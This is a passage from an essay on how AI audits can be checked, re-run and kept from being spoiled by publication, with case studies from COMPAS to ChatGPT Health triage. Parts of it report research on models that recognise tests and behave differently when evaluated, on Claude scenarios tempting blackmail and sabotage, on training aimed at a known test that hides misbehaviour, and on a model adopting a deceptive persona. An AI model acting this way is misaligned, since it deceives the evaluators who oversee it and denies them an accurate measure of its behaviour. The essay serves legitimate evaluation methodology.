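On 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described how the company had strengthened its election safeguards, which are partly meant to direct people to accurate voting information. If any of those changes took effect during October, the testers' October figure mixes answers from before and after. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's figure may be out of date too.

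In January 2024, a group of testers gathered about 50 experts to put voters' questions to five models through developer interfaces. The experts rated half the answers inaccurate. In a Las Vegas Sun article, the testers warned that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

### What a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions can rest on a closed model, a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden process. Their example is ChatGPT in a browser. They contrast closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They identify three obstacles.

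The versioning problem is that a model's name may later refer to a different system. Results from March are informative about the model in September only if the name still refers to the same system, and nobody outside the company can confirm that it does. Once the company retires the model, nobody can repeat the work.

The credit assignment problem is that an outsider can't tell which part of the system produced the behaviour. A chatbot that does arithmetic well may contain a good language model or a mediocre one with a calculator. Web search, filters, system prompts and hidden reasoning steps cause the same problem.

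Finally, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before choosing one, but a fully closed system shows only the resulting text. A doctor who wants to know how close a second diagnosis came to the first needs those probabilities. Asking the chatbot how confident it is can't replace them, because a model has no direct access to its probabilities and the number it writes may not match them.

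Their conclusions, slightly reworded, are:

| Conclusion | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do this (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| This solution works, and anyone can verify it | Yes | Yes |
| The model behaves like this (evaluation) | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning | Yes |
| One model behaves differently from another (comparison) | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
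| A certain ability or design feature explains the behaviour, judging by outputs | Only in principle, if someone deals with all three problems | Yes |
| A certain internal mechanism produces the behaviour | No | Sometimes; it may also take the training data or code |

The saved reply that told someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen is an existence proof, which remains valid after any update. The 6% figure, an evaluation, remains true of the replies the auditor collected in March, but it supports a claim about the chatbot in September only if the chatbot hasn't changed.

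The table is probably too strict for many audits. Michaelov and colleagues have in mind scientists who want to learn something general about language models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots doesn't care whether a dangerous answer came from the model or from a badly written system prompt, because it would be buying both. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if versions were stable, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete products, as long as they didn't claim to know why one did better. They also recommend studying the systems people actually use when the subject is harm to users. For product auditors, then, unstable versions are the most serious obstacle.

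### Ten of fifteen models gone

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked language models to read a prompt and list its parts, such as its rules and conditions. Sarkar sent each model the same prompt several times and measured how much the lists overlapped by dividing the number of items that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. A score of 1 means the lists were identical. The eight models in the final ranking averaged between 0.39 and 0.96.

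Sarkar took the measurements through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar returned to the host on 17 August, it had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in the ranking. The withdrawn models were open, so someone with enough hardware may still be able to run copies, but using different machines and software can change the output.

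Sarkar also checked seven of the study's own claims and assumptions, and only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. That model stayed last in 99% of random resamplings of the prompts. The top model kept its place in only 68%, which isn't surprising given that its score rested on three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. Some prompts had been tested in more than one round, and combining the rounds by a different but equally sensible rule changed the results of four of the eight models.

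Another claim was that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, could not do the task through this host. Sarkar withdrew it after noticing that the study's software cut off any reply that took longer than 60 seconds, and many models that reason at length take longer than that. The time limit is the most likely explanation for the failures, but Sarkar can't confirm this because the host has retired the models.

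Model retirement invalidated only one of the seven claims outright, the assumption that others could re-run the study. Most of the other problems came from small samples and choices in the analysis, and Sarkar found them largely by going back to 293 saved outputs. Sarkar estimates that half the paper could not have been checked from the summary figures alone. This is one study of a rather specialised task, so it doesn't show how often other evaluations would do as badly.

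### New prompts for the same behaviour

If the original model is gone, or the auditor never published her prompts, a checker can still re-test the claim with new prompts. But a different result may be due more to the new prompts than to a flaw in the original audit.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine existing tests of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and caving in to a user. Each test covers several conditions. In the test of caving in, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user pushes back. They then had new scenarios written from a description of each condition and ran the same models on them. Conditions with high rates in the original test tended only weakly to have high rates in the new one, with an average correlation of 0.14, where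 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

The best predictor of how a model would behave on the original tests was how other models had behaved on them, with a correlation of 0.53. The model's own behaviour in new scenarios about the same thing was a much worse predictor, and asking the model how it would behave was almost useless, at 0.04. The new scenarios did better on one test, of AI agents acting against their instructions or their users' interests, where the correlation was 0.56.

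These correlations concern which conditions are worst, and a model's overall failure rate might be more consistent across sets of questions. Still, a checker who writes 200 new questions about medicines and finds a different pattern of failures hasn't shown that the auditor was wrong. The fairest re-test runs the original and new questions on the same day.

### Dated replies and repeated measurement

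Archiving dated replies is the easiest and most lasting remedy. The archive preserves what the system did, even after the company has withdrawn the model, but it can't show what the system does now. It also depends on the auditor's honesty, since nobody can question a retired model again to check whether a surprising reply is plausible. Noting the model's version and the date helps even without an archive, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, because readers then know when to stop assuming that the result still holds.

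Repeated measurement shows when behaviour changes. Full Fact asked questions daily for ten weeks. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) was far larger, putting more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collecting more than 16 million responses. Chara Podimata, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that such studies should become a staple of every American election.

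MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* explains that the researchers asked two kinds of questions. The answers to some should stay the same whatever happens in the world, while news could change the answers to others. If only the second kind of answer changes, the model may just be keeping up with events, but if the first kind changes too, the company has probably changed something. The medicines auditor could do something similar with little extra work by re-sending 20 or 30 of her prompts each month and repeating the whole audit when the answers change. She would learn that the chatbot had changed and roughly when, but not what the company did to it.

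### Open weights and promises of access

An auditor who saves a copy of an open-weight model can test the same version again later. She can also run it without a company's system prompt or filters, so she can attribute the behaviour she sees to the model itself, and she can read the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. Sarkar's experience shows the risk of relying on someone else's server, because a host can withdraw an open model as easily as a closed one.

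However, an audit of an open-weight model doesn't reveal anything about ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to choose an open-weight model whenever they can, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular product tells its customers has to test that product.

A company could instead promise continued access. Michaelov and colleagues would want the company to let users pick an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give some assurance that it was doing both. They knew of no company that offered all of this. Such a promise would make re-runs possible, but if it covered only the developer interface, the app's system prompt and filters could still change.

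### Is it the model on the label?

All of this assumes that the auditor reached the model she named. She may not have if she bought access from a reseller, as researchers sometimes do because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official interface, but only about 37% through each of the three.

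Zhang and colleagues also compared the style of the replies with that of known models, a method called fingerprinting. They tested 24 reseller endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, and 11 failed. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a mismatch is evidence of substitution but not proof. A reseller that passes could also switch models the following week. An auditor who buys through a reseller could therefore blame Google for answers that Google's model never gave. Buying directly from the developer avoids most of this risk, and naming the seller lets readers see it.

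A dishonest provider could also swap in a cheaper model for only some requests, which is much harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and runs her own copy of the model that the provider claims to be using. For each reply, she calculates how surprising its words would be to that model:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

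A reply's surprise is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each word. An honest provider may use a different temperature or other settings, which tend to shift all 200 scores together. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which cancels most of the shift. Replies from a different model still stand out individually. She counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

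The test costs less than 16 cents in requests, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised. Its detection rate varied more. The researchers simulated a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but answered 10% of ordinary requests with another model. The test always detected the substitution when the other model was a DeepSeek model. When it was the previous Qwen release, the test detected it 69% of the time if the replies came from one host, and never if they came from the developer's own platform. Raising the share of swapped replies to 25% increased detection in that last case to only 7%.

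The test needs the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to check what ChatGPT or Claude is running. A provider might also try to recognise test requests and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this risk for tests built on unusual prompts. *API-TAIL* draws its requests from real conversations, coding and mathematics, which makes them harder to recognise.

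## What happened when outsiders checked published audits?

Outsiders have closely examined audits of a criminal-risk score, ChatGPT's medical advice, Russian propaganda in chatbots, and AI-written code. None of these checks simply confirmed or refuted the original audit.

### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe (now Equivant), to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against their later criminal records. Among people with no new offence within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, and published its data and code.

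Northpointe used the same data to argue that COMPAS was fair. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a medium or high score indicated about the same risk for both groups.

Both calculations were right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved versions of the same result: if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards of fairness. Chouldechova's version follows from a short formula for the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags:

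false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. Suppose v and t are both 60% for everyone. In ProPublica's file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The formula then gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%, even though flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend. Lowering the 42% to 26% would require a different v or t for Black defendants. More data couldn't settle which standard a court should care about.

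The file also contained an ordinary mistake, which Barenstein found in 2019 and described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. To measure reoffending within two years, ProPublica needed people it could follow for two years. It dropped people scored too recently if they hadn't reoffended, but kept them if they had. As a result, the file contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, and the overall rate of reoffending was 45.1% instead of about 36.2%.

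ProPublica's main finding largely survived. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend, so surplus reoffenders can't change it. Northpointe's 63% and 59% depend on the number of reoffenders, so the error had inflated them. (It had inflated the 51% and 39% too, but the proof works for any two unequal rates.)

Barenstein found the mistake by plotting how many defendants were scored on each date, which anyone could have done since the file was published in 2016. In the meantime, the file had become a standard dataset for research on algorithmic fairness.

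### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health guidance. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They sent each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The chatbot had to choose a letter, from A (stay at home) through C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department).

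The chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The 64 replies came from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues released the prompts, replies and code, and the journal published its reviewers' comments in a *Peer Review File* (2026). One reviewer ran the code and found it worked. Another worried that so few vignettes supported the main claim. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. If the main test had included those replies, its failure rate would have been about one in six. The same reviewer also said that most of the 16 variations barely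 affected the advice, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the prompt caused many of the failures. The prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Their early experiment tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. On their asthma scenario, three models recommended the emergency department in 0 to 24% of replies when they had to choose a letter, but in 100% when they could answer freely. The paper's title at the time attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability".

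That striking contrast didn't come from the released prompts. The early experiment also removed the system prompt and the answer format together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

The October 2026 version adds a test of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 released vignettes. The team sent each vignette in its original wording and in a patient's words, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models converted the written answers into letters.

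| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Written | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Written answers to patient-style questions now did slightly worse than answers to the original prompt, the reverse of the early result. The team withdrew its general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage and added "only" to the title.

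The replies behind the 50% were mostly sensible, even though the figure appears to confirm the original 52%. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded a C. A doctor who reviewed two of the disputed emergency replies agreed that they amounted to C, but thought C was appropriate and the advice safe. When the team asked the models to answer the same message with a letter, all 12 replies were D.

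Overall, 60% of the written answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to find out. In real use the patient would reply and the advice might change, but the test ended after one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a test that gives scripted answers to the model's questions.

The re-test didn't include ChatGPT Health. It sent six other models the plain version of each vignette through developer interfaces, without the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their plain versions, a rate similar to the six models' 17%. It failed on asthma without test results, the same case that accounted for all of the six models' failures on the original prompts. Most of ChatGPT Health's 33 failures therefore came from variations that the re-test didn't send, so the gap between 52% and 17% doesn't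 show that the other models are safer.

It's also debatable whether all 28 asthma replies were failures. Three physicians on the original team had labelled the cases emergencies, and their agreement across all the vignettes was high. The re-test's reviewing doctor disagreed about asthma, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. One doctor's opinion isn't enough to overturn the label, but most of the headline figure depends on that label.

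Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered the objection about format during peer review. According to the *Peer Review File*, they used one template throughout and tested no alternatives. They chose the forced letter because it gave reproducible results and left less room for interpretation, and they added its drawbacks to the paper's limitations. The re-test gives this defence some support, because its two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the written answers. OpenAI objected more broadly, telling Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service and that the company keeps updating the model.

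The audit shows that ChatGPT Health could tell a patient with worsening asthma to wait a day or two, at least when it had to answer by choosing a letter. But the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

The re-test couldn't check another of the audit's findings, because it queried models through developer interfaces and the finding concerns a crisis-line banner in OpenAI's app. In one vignette, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms, and in none when he added normal laboratory results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

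### Two figures for Kremlin disinformation

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. It tested the chatbots on 15 false claims, each with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard explained this method and gave examples, but didn't publish all the prompts or identify which chatbot gave which answers.

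Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published their prompts with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Of the 416 replies they collected from four chatbots, 21 (5%) repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually while warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers suggested that chatbots cite such sites when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, and found little evidence that Russia had planted material in the models.

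Each study had more than 400 replies, so chance can't explain the gap between 33% and 5%, but the choice of questions could. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for help with it. If chatbots repeated the claim in half of their replies to those prompts and never in reply to a neutral question, the average would be 33%.

NewsGuard's release doesn't let readers match a chatbot's replies across the two studies, even where both asked the same thing, so the 5% figure doesn't refute the 33% figure.

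NewsGuard's design is reasonable for its purpose, because propagandists ask chatbots for help and people who already believe a false claim ask leading questions. But its figure comes from a deliberately difficult test, and reporters can easily turn it into a claim that a third of chatbots' answers about Russia are false.

### A wrong sentence among correct numbers

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) tested the security of infrastructure code written by language models. Such code tells a cloud provider what to set up, such as a storage area and who may read it. Shaw gave 100 tasks to 12 configurations of models from six companies, then ran three automatic scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the scanners flagged about 3.5 times as many problems per component in the models' code as in the human code.

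The first version of the paper described the prompts as stating only what the system should do. If that were so, any insecure setting would have come from the model rather than the prompt, so the result looked like evidence about the models' defaults.

Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no previous connection to the project, then checked the released files without being asked. The published numbers were all correct, but the description of the prompts was wrong. By Chauhan's count, 49 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins, so many of the "vulnerabilities" were what the prompt had requested. Another 41 prompts asked for protective settings, and ten described function alone.

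Shaw confirmed the problem, labelled the prompts again under different rules and published both versions. The two sets of labels agreed on 75 prompts. The table shows how many times as many flagged problems the models' code had as human code:

| Type of prompt | Shaw's labels | Chauhan's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something insecure | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Asks for protection | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Describes function only | 4.0 | 2.5 |
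| All prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The overall gap remained even without the prompts that asked for something insecure, with every configuration having at least 2.4 times as many flagged problems as the human files. The claim about defaults is not adequately supported, because only the function-only prompts could support it and there are too few of them. There are 103 or 149 such files, and the ratio is 2.5 or 4.0, depending on whose labels one uses.

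Shaw acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with people. The human files weren't written for the same tasks, and many are teaching examples. An engineer asked to open a port to the internet would also have produced a flagged file.

Shaw points out that summary tables would never have revealed the mistake, because the tables were correct. Software calculated the numbers directly from the data, but a person wrote the sentence about the prompts, and no check covered it. Shaw has since added a program that compares some of the paper's statements with the released files. It catches the old errors, but somebody still has to decide which statements to test.

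### Who looks, and what they find

Each kind of file exposed a different kind of error. Barenstein needed the individual records to see that ProPublica had kept the wrong people in its dataset. Chauhan needed the prompts to see that the description was false, and the models' files to work out how much of the result depended on it. The ChatGPT Health release shows which four vignettes produced the 52%, and it let another team test the same cases in other formats. None of these files could settle which kind of fairness a court should prefer, or whether a wheezing man who can still talk needs an ambulance.

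Running the code is a much weaker check than reading the data. The reviewer of the ChatGPT Health code reported that it worked. This was useful to check, but the code would have worked just as well with one emergency vignette or a hundred.

Most of the people who checked these audits had a particular reason to do so. Northpointe was defending its product, and Chauhan was developing a tool for checking repairs to the same kind of code. An audit that is less famous or less threatening to a business may go unread for years. These four cases are known because someone checked, so they can't show how many unexamined audits contain similar mistakes.

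Authors can also find errors in their own files, as Shaw did. Three faults in Shaw's software produced no error message. One discarded a scanner's reports whenever a model's name contained a full stop, another counted tasks with no generated file as perfectly secure, and the third turned a 14% decrease into a 2,528% increase.

### When the recheck goes wrong

A recheck can also be wrong, because it depends on its own prompts, code and judges. The first ChatGPT Health re-test drew too general a conclusion from the team's own scenarios, and only the later test on the released cases corrected it. That later test still relied on a single doctor to check its rewritten cases, and its main statistical tests do not account for many of the vignettes coming in closely related pairs. The team has released its own prompts, replies and judgements, so others can check them.

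Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document how their own software misled them. They wanted to know whether five safety benchmarks measure what they should, so they edited the questions and checked whether the scores of two small open models changed. A trivial layout change shouldn't affect a score much, but on most of these tests a change in what the question is about should.

On two of the benchmarks, none of the layout edits reached the text that the software scored. The program changed the labels on the answer options in one place, but the scoring code built its prompts elsewhere without using the new labels, so the models were answering the original questions again. The scores barely changed, and a reader would have concluded that the benchmarks were stable. The team's earlier check had missed the fault because it examined prompts from a different part of the program.

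The software also had trouble recognising answers. On a test of truthfulness, it found no answer in 56% of one model's replies and marked them wrong. An edit that changed how the model phrased its replies could therefore change the score even if the answers stayed the same.

While repairing the layout fault, the team introduced a new one. The revised scorer retrieved probabilities for only the most likely next words. When the words it needed weren't on that list, it treated them all as impossible, and the measured effect of the edits fell to exactly zero. Li and colleagues noticed only because they checked the probabilities behind the scores after the rerun.

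They now propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit, including looking at the scorer's raw output after every repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but this is little evidence against the benchmarks, since two of the checks were still only proposals and could not be passed. The study covers only two models and the faults they happened to find, so it doesn't show how common such faults are elsewhere. But printing a few prompts exactly as the model received them would have easily caught the most misleading faults. This takes minutes, and a checker can publish the printed prompts along with the verdict.

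## Does publishing the test spoil it?

Suppose the auditor of the medicines chatbot publishes her 200 prompts in March, with the replies and labels. Readers can check her 6%, but the chatbot's maker can also train the next version on those exact questions. If she re-runs the audit in September and finds 1%, she can't easily tell whether patients are safer.

Publication can't have affected the March figure, because the prompts weren't public when she ran the test. It can affect later rounds, and audits that reuse other people's published prompts. The prompts may slip into training data by accident, or the company may deliberately tune its model to them. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. All three usually make the measured failure rate too low. People who want harmful output may also copy the prompts, which mainly endangers the public rather than the accuracy of the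 figure.

### Leaks into training data

Developers train models on web text, which can include published tests. Researchers call this contamination. The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a model to fix a fault in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task prompting one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce what it had memorised. All three reproduced the published fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

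OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible partly because the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Those tasks are worth about six points on the 500-task benchmark, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

A coding test has correct answers, so a leak tends to raise the score. The effect of a leak on a safety test is harder to isolate. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote a public collection of harmful requests from 2024 and gave 14 models both versions. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), the models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower. Contamination would produce this drop, but so would harder prompts, and the new ones were meant to be more realistic.

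The same doubt applies to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts for models that screen out harmful requests. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer a question correctly but fail a reworded version. They also often fail the original and answer the reworded version correctly, which memorisation can't explain.

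Contamination can also make a model behave worse. Publishing an audit's replies may put hundreds of examples of bad behaviour online. According to a system card that Willison quotes, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on transcripts Anthropic had released from its own research. Anthropic largely but not completely removed the behaviour with further training. Willison notes that it also began adding canary strings to its released transcripts. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find a file and exclude it from training data. Adding one takes the auditor little effort, but it only works if developers filter for it.

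### Tuning to a known test

Anthropic has measured what happens when a developer trains for a particular test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on replies that resisted the temptation.

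| Training | Failure rate on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 good replies | 15% |
| Replies that also reasoned about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |

An outsider who re-ran only those scenarios would have reported that Anthropic had eliminated about 95% of the problem. But training on similar scenarios did not improve results on the team's held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

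The training scenarios resembled the test but weren't copied from it, so a developer doesn't need an auditor's exact prompts to train for a test. A good description of the method may be enough. But a low score doesn't prove that a developer gamed the test. The team got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. That version also did better on a broader audit, a difference that the test scores alone couldn't have shown.

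### Models that recognise a test

Keeping prompts private does little to stop a model from recognising them as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and say whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI's private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones, mostly because of their format.

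A model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it at the time, or may have noticed without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older one. It mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

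If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the audit's failure rate will be too low. The size of this effect is disputed. Some studies reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues found that models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely. Another found that adding or removing such remarks barely changed the answers. In a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, making audits of cheating more realistic raised the rate at which they passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the model cheated.

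Publication could still make it easier for models to recognise tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models that have learned how tests are designed may score as safer, even if they never mention a test. That would be a drawback of publishing the method as well as the prompts.

### Prompts that help the wrong people

The danger of misuse from publishing a test depends on what the prompts and replies contain. Mistral Large scored only 0.30 on the 2024 prompts that Naphade and colleagues re-ran, so it still gave a lot of help with prompts that had been public for about two years. But a model that helps so readily would probably also help someone who asked in their own words. Publication adds more danger when a prompt contains a clever way around safeguards, or when the replies contain a working plan, as in the GAO tests whose details the agency withheld.

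As developers adapt, tricks of this kind lose their effect and the old test's failure rate falls, but the lower rate may be of little use in predicting how models will respond to the next trick.

### Where the worry is weak

Sometimes the auditor wants the company to train on her findings. Training the chatbot to warn people who take warfarin about ibuprofen benefits patients, even if the company only wanted a better score. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific way around a model's safeguards. The auditor would be wrong only if she treated the better score as evidence about drug combinations that neither she nor the company had tested.

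Ordinary questions are also hard to spoil. The testers who took voters' questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions could publish them all, because a company that prepared for them would have to get the deadlines and polling rules right, which is what the testers wanted. Knowing a question in advance is a bigger advantage when the question is used to test for something broader, such as whether an agent cheats.

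Auditors can also take ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Their rates of misbehaviour differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replies to OpenAI's recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That's weak but useful for auditors who can't see private chats. However, the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may have been trained on them.

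### What each compromise costs

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can get a score without the ability the test is meant to measure. The model may have seen the test itself, the documents behind the questions, or later news that gives away the answers. It may also have learned the pattern of the questions, or find the answers during the test. Keeping the prompts private prevents only the first. The last matters for chatbots that search the web, because they could find the auditor's published answer key. Two coders checked 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five, although they often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

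Auditors have several ways to protect a test, and most make it harder for readers to check:

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Cost to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a sample and hold out the rest | Most prompts stay out of training data | They can't inspect the hidden prompts |
| Release everything later | The test stays usable for a while | They can't check the result while it's news |
| Write fresh prompts each round | Preparing for the old prompts helps less | They can't easily compare rounds |
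| Generate prompts from a public recipe and a seed | Anyone can make new prompts of the same kind | Little, if the recipe works exactly |
| Record a fingerprint before testing | The auditor can't secretly change the prompts | None, once she releases the prompts |
| Let a trusted third party run private tests | Prompts and dangerous replies stay secret | They have to trust the tester |

The auditor could publish 50 of her 200 prompts, chosen at random, and hold back the other 150. If the chatbot later does much better on the public prompts, the company has probably trained on them. But with a failure rate of about 6% and five replies per prompt, a gap of up to about six points could be due to chance, so she would need a much larger prompt set to detect a smaller gap. The hidden prompts also become less secret each time she uses them, because the company's servers receive them.

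Keeping prompts private can also hide mistakes. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers and AI agents then examined the tasks for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% were broken, for example because the scoring rejected correct solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Outsiders couldn't have found those faults if the tasks had been private. NewsGuard's figure for Kremlin disinformation was similarly hard to check because NewsGuard didn't publish its prompts.

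Delaying publication by six months would protect the prompts for one more round. But the company may have retired the model by then, in which case nobody could re-run the test.

Models are less likely to have memorised new prompts. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three recent models were much worse at guessing missing parts of newly generated questions than of existing ones. But new prompts can also change the failure rate, so the auditor should run the old and new sets together once. She can then publish the old set in full.

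The auditor could write a program that generates prompts by combining drugs, symptoms and patients at random. A number called a seed fixes the program's random choices, so anyone who runs it with the same seed gets the same prompts. She would keep the seed secret until the test was over, then use a new one next time. Using the same program makes the rounds easier to compare than writing new prompts each time would. The company can also run the program, and generate thousands of practice questions. That practice may teach the chatbot about drug interactions if the program covers enough drugs, but if the program uses only a few sentence patterns, the chatbot may learn those instead.

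A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing even one comma produces a different digest, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. If the auditor publishes the digest before the test and the prompts afterwards, anyone can check that they match. She should record the digest somewhere public that she can't edit later, such as the registry that holds her plan. Otherwise she could record digests for three prompt sets and mention only the one with the most striking result.

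A trusted third party can test for dangers that nobody should describe in public. Readers then depend on its competence and independence, although a second organisation could repeat part of the work in private.

For the medicines audit, I expect secrecy to do more harm than good, but publishing a fingerprint before the test and releasing everything afterwards has almost no downside. She can write new prompts for September.

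### A frozen test, step by step

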